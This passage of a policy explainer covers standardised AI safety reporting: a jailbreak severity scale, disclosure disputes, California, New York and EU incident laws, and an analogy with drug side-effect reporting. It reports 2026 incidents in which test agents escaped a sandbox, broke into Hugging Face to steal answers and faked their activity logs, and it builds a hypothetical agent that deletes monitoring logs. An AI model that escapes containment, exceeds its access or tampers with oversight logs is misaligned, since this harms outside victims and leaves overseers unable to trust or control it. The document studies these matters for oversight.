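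Capability gain needs a special rule because an ordinary sum would award points for breadth even to a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new. Such a jailbreak is no more useful to them on a thousand targets than on one. Breadth needs no such rule, because a jailbreak that scores zero for breadth still works on one vulnerability.

The total does not show how a jailbreak scored on each axis. Suppose one jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain and 1 on each of the other axes, while another scores 1, 1, 2 and 2. Both total 6, so both start at the same level, but the first adds much more to what attackers can do, while the second is easier to find and use. A common record should therefore include all four scores as well as the level, just as it should include the counts behind a percentage.

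### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in Log4j, a logging tool built into many Java programs. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic asks what rating a jailbreak would get if it led a model to find Log4Shell, and gives three versions of the example.

Two of the three cases are set in December 2021, on the assumption that no other tool or model could find the flaw. The jailbreak therefore provides a real capability gain, so the rater goes on to score the other axes. The third is set today, when the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The model does essentially the same thing as in the other two cases, but the attacker no longer needs its help, so the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

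A rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools and models the rater used for comparison. Without them, a reader in 2027 could not tell whether a jailbreak rated CJS-3 in 2026 was still dangerous. Over time, the capability gain score falls as public tools improve, while the discoverability score rises as word of the method spreads, reaching its maximum once the method is public.

By this standard, the examples in Amazon's report would probably get a capability gain of zero or close to it, since all eight comparison models could write the same exploit code. Anthropic drafted the rule after the dispute, and it favours Anthropic's side. The principle is still sensible, because blocking one source of help does little if attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere. Moussouris had also judged the response excessive before any scale existed.

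If the moving baseline includes models that attackers can jailbreak as easily as FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5, however, one company's weak safeguards lower the severity rating of failures at every other company. The lower rating may be accurate at the time, but it would have to rise again if the weak model's developer fixed its safeguards. Someone would need to repeat the comparison, and a developer whose old jailbreak would now be rated more severe would have little reason to volunteer.

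### The Frontier Model Forum's version

Anthropic wrote the first draft of the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving trusted organisations access to Mythos for defensive work. In November the Frontier Model Forum also proposed a rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Forum's system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft.

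The Forum is a broader sponsor than the four companies named above, because its members also include OpenAI and Meta, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. Its members have had an agreement since March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. A common rating would let a company that receives such a warning see immediately how urgent the sender thought it was. However, the Forum's proposal does not commit its members to using the scale, and some developers, such as xAI, do not belong to the Forum.

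### What happened with CVSS

Both proposals borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares jailbreaks to software flaws. Software companies learned long ago that they could not eliminate every flaw, so they needed a way to decide which to fix first. The same seems to be true of jailbreaks. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

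CVSS gave companies, security teams and regulators a common language, but many organisations used the score alone to decide what to fix. This worked badly because the basic score measures how much damage a flaw could do in theory and leaves out whether anyone is exploiting it and whether the vulnerable computer is reachable from outside. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random.

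Security specialists responded by adding other measures. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that use it to prioritise flaws can cover the same risk with about an eighth of the work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced its CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a decision procedure that considers more of the circumstances.

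The jailbreak scale avoids part of this problem, because capability gain compares the model with the tools attackers actually have. But none of its four axes measures whether anyone is using the jailbreak or what the model can access. The same jailbreak might make a customer service chatbot write something embarrassing and let an attacker take over an agent that controls a company's servers. A common record could have separate fields for evidence of active use and a description of the affected product, so that readers do not have to rely on the severity level alone.

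A severity scale also depends on raters giving the same jailbreak similar scores. If one rater scores only one point higher than another on every axis, their totals differ by four, as much as the whole range of the capability gain axis. That could easily move a jailbreak up a level or more. If each level were five times as serious as the last, raters two levels apart would disagree about the danger by a factor of 25.

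The companies could measure this disagreement before anyone relies on the scale. They could ask raters at several companies and outside organisations to separately score twenty jailbreaks that developers have already fixed, then publish the spread of scores for each axis. If raters agreed on breadth but not on capability gain, the sponsors would know which definition to rewrite. Reed and colleagues took a similar precaution when they scored model reports against STREAM.

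Competing scales are another danger. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which covers poisoned training data and misaligned agents as well as jailbreaks. Its founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so some of the same companies are involved in both efforts. Resilient Cyber favors making the jailbreak scale part of AIVSS or another project with a wide range of participants, because a scale that developers own invites doubts about ratings of their own models. The article's author helped found AIVSS, but the concern about ownership is still reasonable.

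### When developers and reporters disagree

Those doubts already exist, because developers normally rate the jailbreaks that outsiders report to them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models withstand attack. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. In his experience, developers listen to findings but dispute how serious they are, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

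Researchers without such contacts have fewer options. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers need the company's approval to take part, must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and cannot see the rubric for rating their work. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

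A shared scale would make disagreements about severity more specific, though everyone would still have the same incentive to skew their ratings. Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak of a model from Alder, one of the imaginary developers, and scores it 3, 2, 1 and 1 on the four axes, while Alder scores it 1, 2, 1 and 1. Anyone can see from the scores that they disagree only about capability gain, which an outsider could not tell if they had exchanged only the words "serious" and "minor". The researcher and Alder can then settle much of the argument by giving the same tasks to other available models, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report.

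The scale would have helped in June for the same reason. Officials who thought the jailbreak exposed Mythos-level abilities would have had to claim a high capability gain, and Anthropic could have answered with its comparison tests. If they were instead worried that the method would work on more dangerous tasks, they would have had to claim greater breadth, which requires different tests. In an emergency the government might still have acted first, but both sides would have known which tests to run.

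The rule against lowering a provisional level protects reporters less than it appears to, because a developer that wants a low rating can give low scores at the start. A zero for capability gain ends the process regardless of the other scores, so disputes will probably concentrate on that axis. A rater who gives a zero should have to name the tools or models that can do the same thing and show the results, so that the reporter can check them.

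Checking also requires permission to disclose findings. The NDAs for the weapons programmes bar researchers from disclosing theirs without the company's consent, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks that it has fixed. These NDAs may also stop a researcher from warning a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can submit without an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the June shutdown, and want the same terms for biology and other dangerous subjects.

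They support the CJS scale but would add a right of appeal. An independent expert would rate a disputed jailbreak against the published rubric. The developer could overrule the expert only with approval from its leadership, and would have to publish how often it did so. A common record could list the scores from the developer, the reporter and the independent expert together, much as Every Eval Ever keeps conflicting results from two valid runs.

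In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a separate clearinghouse to receive reports, rate them, notify every affected developer at once and set a deadline for publication. In software security, the CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role since 1988, and no single company can keep a flaw secret indefinitely. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the Center's existing process, though it still depends on developers choosing to respond.

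## Meeting overlapping legal duties to report results and incidents

Developers can ignore a report that reaches them through FLARE-AI, but a growing number of laws require them to file reports of their own. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, covers frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, all of which include incident reporting. The European Union has had rules for the most capable models since August 2025. A single event can fall under several of these laws. Filling in one record and sending it to every authority would save a developer a lot of work, but this is possible only where the laws require the same information.

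### The rules in California, New York and Europe

The California Legislature acted first among the states, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. New York then revised its own law to resemble it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, dates the final version to 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition of an incident almost word for word. In Europe, the AI Act sets the duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 adds details, such as deadlines, for developers that sign it.

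| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Report on test results | Public report at release | The same | Full report to the AI Office, public summary where necessary |
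| Reportable incident | Four kinds, listed below | The same four | Death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same | No separate deadline |
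| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | The same | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

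Both states call a reportable event a "critical safety incident". It can be any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

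A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The thresholds for computing power matter as much as these definitions. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that his company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If California and New York count operations as Anthropic does, neither state requires incident reports about those models, although California encourages them. Many of these models could still exceed the European threshold, which is ten times lower.

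New York is preparing for enforcement. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for large developers, who must register by 1 January 2027.

### One model report for several laws

A single system card can easily meet the two states' requirements for test results. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the reports as identical. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took under their own safety policies.

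Neither law specifies a format for the summaries. A developer could attach common records to its system card and comply in both states, but it could also comply with a few paragraphs that leave out the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. The laws therefore allow a common record but give developers no reason to adopt one.

They do make it riskier to falsify one. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. If Alder, one of the imaginary developers, recorded that its model had ten attempts at each virology question when it had only one, the attorney general could seek a penalty, provided the error misled readers about catastrophic risk.

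The states' redaction rules would also suit a common record. Developers may remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but they must keep the original for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of information they removed and why. The record could hold this description in a "withheld" field.

Large developers must also send the states some results that never reach the public. These are summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models, normally due every three months. The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to one confidential portal for both these summaries and incident reports. The summaries could be more revealing than system cards. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New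 Legislation* that developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

Signatories to the European Code commit to reporting more than either state requires. They send the AI Office a detailed report on the model's risks and the tests used to assess them, and publish a shorter version if necessary. A developer that stored its results as common records, and marked who can see each field, could produce both versions and the American summaries from the same files.

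### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a controlled test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts the Every Eval Ever database. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that the models were trying to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards to measure how well they could hack. The public later learned that systems from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

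None of these cases triggered California's reporting duty. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and it expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The first reason is sound for three of the four kinds of incident. The second is doubtful because the exclusion applies only to deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking.

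Deception may have been the best ground for requiring a report. METR's investigation, published in late August, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. If they did this to mislead OpenAI's monitoring, the incident could be of the fourth kind, which requires no injury. It would still have to show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law contains no test for that. Snow gave his opinion about two weeks before METR published its findings.

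Authorities then sought information by other means. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reports that California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for details about its models' security, a day after news of a federal inquiry into several developers. The state sued OpenAI in November. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports the attorney general's view that OpenAI's poor security had made the attack "entirely foreseeable".

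The European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. However, The Next Web's October article *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* says some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to tests of this kind because it exempts research.

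OpenAI opposed SB 53 but later asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders can't easily judge how the law has worked so far, because incident reports are confidential and the state's first annual summary, which will give only anonymised totals, is not due until 2027. At the August hearing, the chair of the responsible Assembly committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

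### An invented incident on three forms

Suppose Alder tests an unreleased model, alder-5, on hacking tasks with its safeguards off. On 1 March 2027 the model escapes the test environment and copies payroll files from a Belgian company's server. It also deletes lines from the log that Alder uses to monitor it. Alder's staff discover the break-in at 9 a.m. on 3 March and the deleted lines at 9 a.m. on 8 March. Nobody is hurt, and repairs cost $400,000.

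Suppose also that Alder trained the model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, develops it in New York, has customers in California and Europe, and has signed the European Code. The table compares what Alder would enter on each form. The California and New York laws require the same four fields at a minimum: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use.

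| Information | California and New York | European Code | How well the forms match |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | "Short and plain statement" | Chain of events | Coincide |
| When it happened | One date | Start and end dates | Translatable, because the start date can fill the states' field |
| Internal use | Yes or no | No field of its own | Translatable as part of the description |
| Model | No field of its own | Required | Translatable as part of the description |
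| Harm and victims | Only where they explain why the event qualifies | Required | Translatable |
| Cause and response | Not required | Required, with more detail in later reports | Translatable in one direction, because the states' forms may lack the facts |
| Why the event qualifies | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | One of the AI Act's kinds of harm | Conflict |
| When the deadline starts | Discovery in California, a determination or reasonable belief in New York | Awareness of the model's involvement | Conflict |

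Most of the table supports using a common record. If the record contains everything the European form needs, a simple program could produce the facts for the other two. The reverse would not work, because nobody can reconstruct a cause or a list of victims from a two-sentence description.

In California and New York, the incident is not of the first or third kind, because nobody was hurt and $400,000 is far below the $1 billion needed for a catastrophe. It could still count as deception, because the agent deleted log entries that Alder relied on. The exclusion for evaluations probably does not apply, since the test was not designed to elicit the deletion. Alder would then have to decide whether the deletion showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Its lawyers might reasonably decide that it did not in one state while an official in the other decides that it did, even though the two laws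 use the same wording.

In Europe, the break-in matters more than the deleted log lines. The payroll files contain personal data, so copying them could breach obligations that protect fundamental rights, and the Code sets a specific deadline for reporting cyberattacks. However, Alder could argue that the research exemption covers a test of an unreleased model.

The AI Act and California's law each cover some events that the other leaves out, so a developer cannot comply everywhere by following the stricter one. If a chatbot on the market gives someone bad medical advice and that person dies, this could be a serious incident in Europe. It would not normally count in California, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it. If a model deceives its developer's monitoring during ordinary internal work and causes no harm, California may require a report, but the AI Act's definition does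 not cover such an event.

Even a single law can use one term in two ways. SB 53's reporting rules count the theft of model weights as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or is injured, while its whistleblower rules also include thefts that cause only property damage. A program that matched records by that label alone would treat the two meanings as the same.

Each deadline depends on when its reporting period starts. If the Code's five-day limit for cyberattacks runs from the discovery of the break-in, Alder must report to the AI Office by 8 March, the day it finds the deleted lines. If the event is reportable in the United States only because of those lines, New York's deadline is 9 a.m. on 11 March and California's is 23 March. The record needs separate times for the event, the first sign of trouble and each later discovery, because these deadlines cannot be calculated from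 a single "date" field.

A common incident record could therefore have a shared set of facts and a separate legal entry for each authority. Alder would fill in the description, model and times once. It would then state, for each law, whether it considered the event reportable, on what grounds, and who decided. A translator could copy these conclusions but not convert one law's conclusion into another's, just as it could not convert "High" into "ASL-3".

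### When one authority accepts another's form

Lawmakers can remove some duplicate work by letting one report satisfy two authorities. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares its intent to follow that document then meets the state's reporting rules by following it. New York has a similar clause, but the developer must also send the state a copy of each federal report when it files the report.

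New York's version is better for a common record because its copying rule lets one form serve both state and federal officials. California's clause does not require that the state receive the federal report, so state officials might have to ask the federal government for it.

For now, these clauses have little to apply to. The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Mission Local, although federal guidance could also qualify. They also cover only federal rules, so a report to New York does not replace one to California, or vice versa. Alder would have to file twice, even though the two forms have the same four fields.

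Narayan proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York is well placed to start, since its AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services. With a shared secure channel, states wouldn't each have to build their own, and a second state could learn of an incident without waiting for the developer to report it. The legal definitions would stay the same, so if New York forwarded Alder's report, California would still have to decide whether the event was reportable there.

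Officials also need enough detail to decide which reports to look at first. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing laws like SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) identify this sorting as one of California's early design choices and want the state to ensure that it receives enough information on serious incidents. Four short fields are probably too few for that. New York can add to them more easily because its law expressly allows the new office to consider further requirements, including information gathered after an incident.

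### The OECD's common framework

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to write a form that any country could use. Its *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) contains 29 criteria covering the incident, the harm and the people affected, the economic setting, and technical matters such as the system's data, model and task. Only a small core is mandatory, and governments can choose how much of the rest to require.

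Making the field that identifies the model optional follows the logic of Beck's theorem. A journalist or a member of the public can report a harmful event without knowing which model caused it, but a regulator that wanted to count incidents by model would have to require developers to fill it in.

The OECD's definition of an incident is closer to Europe's than to California's. It includes harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment, whether the AI system caused them directly or indirectly. It has no threshold like California's $1 billion. The OECD also defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Alder's case would be an incident because the Belgian company suffered harm. If the agent had left the test environment but reached nothing outside Alder, the event would have been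 a hazard.

Regulators differ on how much harm makes an event reportable, so a common record should describe actual and possible harm in separate fields. Each authority could then choose whether to include near misses. However, the framework cannot make developers file reports, and it was not designed to carry the details of a frontier model's test, such as the limits on an agent's tools. Developers would need to add fields for those details.

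### Sharing, reporting and responding

A single record can be shared through more than one channel. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. The last row applies this distinction to Alder's case.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
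|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After a defined event, by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
| Direction | Between all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |
| In Alder's case | Warning other developers how the agent got out | Filing with New York, California and the AI Office | Disconnecting the agent and helping the Belgian company |

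The Forum opposes merging them, mainly because sharing is usually voluntary and depends on trust. Developers would share less if warning others about a weakness meant they had to file a legal report. The Forum also wants reportable incidents defined narrowly and precisely. Officials might miss serious cases among thousands of trivial ones if every anomaly counted, and vague terms would lead companies to report different things. The Forum would leave near misses and early warnings to voluntary channels.

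It also warns that a short deadline can force a company to report an incident before it knows the cause, which leads to unreliable reports. It adds that an authority that receives reports may not have the staff or the plans to act on them.

Lawmakers have largely dealt with the reasonable concern about deadlines. The two states ask for a short statement that need not give a cause, and they let developers amend it later. The European Code calls for a first report, followed by updates and a final report. A common record could work the same way if each new version kept the same case number and showed what had changed.

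The case for narrow definitions is weaker. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which would have to file the reports. Two months after the Forum published its advice, the OpenAI disclosure showed that a narrow definition can exclude more than near misses. Models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, yet California did not require a report. The Forum's voluntary channel might not have warned Hugging Face either, because the Forum has piloted sharing only among its six members, which do not include the company.

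The worry that sharing could trigger legal duties is harder to resolve, because in New York the reporting period can start when a developer learns enough to believe that an incident has occurred. Suppose Alder warns Birch, the other imaginary developer, and Birch searches its logs and finds that its own agent did the same thing. Birch then has 72 hours to report the event if it qualifies, so it might prefer not to search. Lawmakers could bar the use of a shared warning as evidence against the company that sent it, while keeping the duty to report the underlying event. That would protect Alder, but Birch would still have a reason not to search.

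The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* lists interoperability with incident reporting, where appropriate, among the Forum's aims. Alder could use the same description and model identifier in a warning to rivals and a report to New York, with different permissions for each. It could also attach a rating from the jailbreak scale if the incident involved a failed safeguard.

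### How rival drug companies report side effects

Competing drug companies keep private databases of suspected side effects, but for decades they have sent regulators individual case reports in a common format called E2B. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry associations, maintains the format.

Suppose a nurse tells a company that a patient's liver failed after taking its drug. The report then goes through these steps:

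1. The company enters the case in its own database. For a valid report it needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction.
2. Staff translate the nurse's words into a term from MedDRA, a medical dictionary that regulators and companies share.
3. The company gives the case a worldwide unique identifier.
4. Its software exports the case as an E2B file and sends it to each regulator that requires it. American rules generally allow 15 calendar days for a reaction that is both serious and unexpected.
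5. If the company later learns that the patient recovered, it sends an update with the same identifier.

In Clark's terms, E2B is a spanning layer and the export software is a translator. The companies' databases can differ as much as Ethernet and token ring networks do. Drug regulators, like AI regulators, differ in what they require, and E2B has room for regional fields alongside the common ones.

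The law gave drug companies a reason to build the translators. To sell a drug in the United States or Europe, a company has to report its side effects, and regulators there require electronic filing, so nobody had to persuade each company that sharing was in its interest. AI developers now have legal duties to report too, but these cover far fewer events, and no authority requires a common file format.

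The shared dictionary, MedDRA, took more work. It has more than 80,000 terms at its most detailed level, grouped under broader ones. If one doctor writes "liver failure" and another writes "hepatic failure", a program can still count them together. AI safety has no comparable vocabulary. One developer could describe Alder's incident as a "sandbox escape", another as "unauthorised network access" and a third as a "containment failure". With a common dictionary, analysts could group these terms without deciding which law the incident falls under.

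The identifier lets regulators recognise a case that reaches them by different routes. Later senders are supposed to keep the identifier that the first sender assigned. This works well when a report passes along a chain, but less well when two people report the same event independently. If the nurse tells the company and the patient writes directly to the regulator, neither knows that the other has reported, and the case may get two identifiers.

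Duplicates are a serious problem because analysts look for drugs that appear in unusually many reports of a reaction, and six copies of one case can look like a pattern. Norén, Orre and colleagues (2007), in *Duplicate Detection in Adverse Drug Reaction Surveillance*, tested a statistical method for finding duplicates in the World Health Organization's database. The method found 63% of the known duplicates, and 71% of the pairs it flagged were real. At those rates, it would find 630 of 1,000 duplicate pairs, miss 370 and wrongly flag about 260 other pairs.

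AI incidents will produce duplicates too, because the victim and the developer may each know only part of what happened. Hugging Face detected the July break-in, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test only later, according to KQED, and published its account the following week. California accepts incident reports from members of the public as well as developers, so both companies could have filed before either knew the other's role. A common record would need a way to link two case numbers after someone discovers they refer to the same event. Exact times and network addresses would help match the reports, though only officials and the companies involved should see those details.

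Under-reporting is the larger failure in medicine. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. A strict duty on companies does little to fix this, because companies can report only the cases they learn about, and many doctors and patients never report.

An AI developer is better placed than a drug company to find its own incidents. Alder's agent runs on Alder's computers and leaves logs there, while a drug company cannot watch its patients. But if the duty to report begins when a developer discovers an incident, the developer has a reason not to search its logs. An agent may also delete the entries that would have revealed the incident. A law could require developers to monitor tests in which safeguards are off and to state in each report who or what detected the incident. If outsiders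 kept finding incidents first, regulators would have reason to suspect that developers were missing others.

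## Getting competing developers to adopt and maintain the layer

Regulators could require drug companies to file reports in the E2B format, but no authority could make the world's networks adopt IP, which spread mainly because network operators wanted it. They had three reasons to want it, and not all of them apply to safety results.

Each network that joined the Internet benefited immediately. A university that connected in the 1980s could exchange mail and files with every site already online. A common reporting layer would divide its benefits less evenly. In the earlier example of six developers and five kinds of reader, a common form saves work only for the readers, whose adaptations fall from 30 to 5. The developers, who had adapted nothing before, have to write six translators in total.

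IP's specification was also open, so anyone could read it for free and write software that followed it without asking permission. The US Defense Department funded an implementation that the University of California, Berkeley, distributed with its Unix operating system. A reporting layer can easily be open in the same way, and Every Eval Ever largely is already.

Finally, companies could make money by translating between networks. A router maker could buy an Ethernet card and a token ring card, study the standards and sell a machine that joined the two, without help from either network's owner. But Alder, one of the imaginary developers, doesn't sell its private harness, so only Alder can write the translator. Other firms could sell tools for checking and reading records, but only once Alder had produced some.

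Government pressure does not guarantee adoption either. From 1990, the US government required federal agencies to ask for OSI, a family of network standards that competed with TCP/IP, when they bought networking products. Many agencies bought OSI products but kept using TCP/IP, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. A developer could similarly respond to a badly written reporting rule by filing valid records with nearly every optional field blank.

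### Developers with poor results

A developer whose model did badly on a safety test might have to publish the score, even though it seems to gain nothing by doing so. Two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, separately showed why in 1981. Suppose five developers know that their safeguards fail against 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of attacks, and customers prefer safer models.

1. If nobody publishes, customers assume the average of 6% for everyone. The developers at 2% and 4% do better by publishing.
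2. Customers now assume 8% for the three silent developers, so the one at 6% publishes too.
3. The average for the last two is 9%, so the developer at 8% publishes.
4. Only the worst developer is still silent, and customers can guess why.

This works only if customers know that the scores exist, believe the published ones and care about the differences. Even supermarket shoppers don't fully meet these conditions. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) examines sales of salad dressing before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. The low-fat dressings already had labels, but most of the high-fat ones did not, and the fattiest lost market share once the law required labels. Some shoppers had evidently not treated a missing label as bad news.

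AI customers have little reason to demand evaluation results for the most serious risks. A company choosing a coding assistant gains little from knowing the assistant's virology score, because the victims of an engineered pathogen would mostly be people outside the company. A high score for a dangerous ability can even help sales, since a model that finds software flaws is also useful to defenders. The same company would care much more about a jailbreak that made its chatbot leak customer data. Buyers are therefore more likely to demand records of how well safeguards work than of what a model could do without them.

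Insurers could ask for safety records in the common format before covering a company that uses AI, much as they ask about passwords and backups before covering it against hacking. After a few years of claims, they could check whether jailbreak scores predict data leaks. But they would have no claims history for a pandemic that someone started with a model's help, and no insurer could pay for the damage.

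For catastrophic risks, the law is then the most reliable way to reach developers who would rather not disclose. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up an evaluation regime, and would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the other two would rely on independent organisations.

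A regulator with these powers could also prescribe the form in which developers report results. However, Congress has passed none of the three, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. By then developers might have settled on a common form, or on several incompatible ones.

### What members of the Frontier Model Forum share

Rivals already exchange some safety information in private. All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025, after about a year of work with their experts and lawyers on its scope and legal protections. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories, which correspond only partly to the contents of a common record:

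| Category | Examples | Place in a common record |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data | Severity scores, with the attack itself restricted |
| Threats | People trying to steal or manipulate a model, and their methods | Incident record, if an attack takes place |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with CBRN weapons, hacking, acting without human control | Test result and its conditions |

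In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve harmless or harmful ends.

The update is good evidence that competitors can exchange sensitive findings through a confidential channel, but it is weak evidence of how much they exchange, because it doesn't include the number of warnings or an example of one that led to a fix.

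Sharing information only among members gives developers an incentive that a public layer lacks. A member that shares a jailbreak can expect warnings in return, and its customers never see the embarrassing details. Because the information stays private, regulators, researchers and non-members cannot use it.

*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum director's statement to a congressional subcommittee, lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index are not members: xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai. These five have the lowest grades for risk assessment. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Meserole urged lawmakers to build on existing channels instead of creating new ones. That is sensible for urgent warnings, but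 a warning channel for six companies cannot replace public records from every company.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

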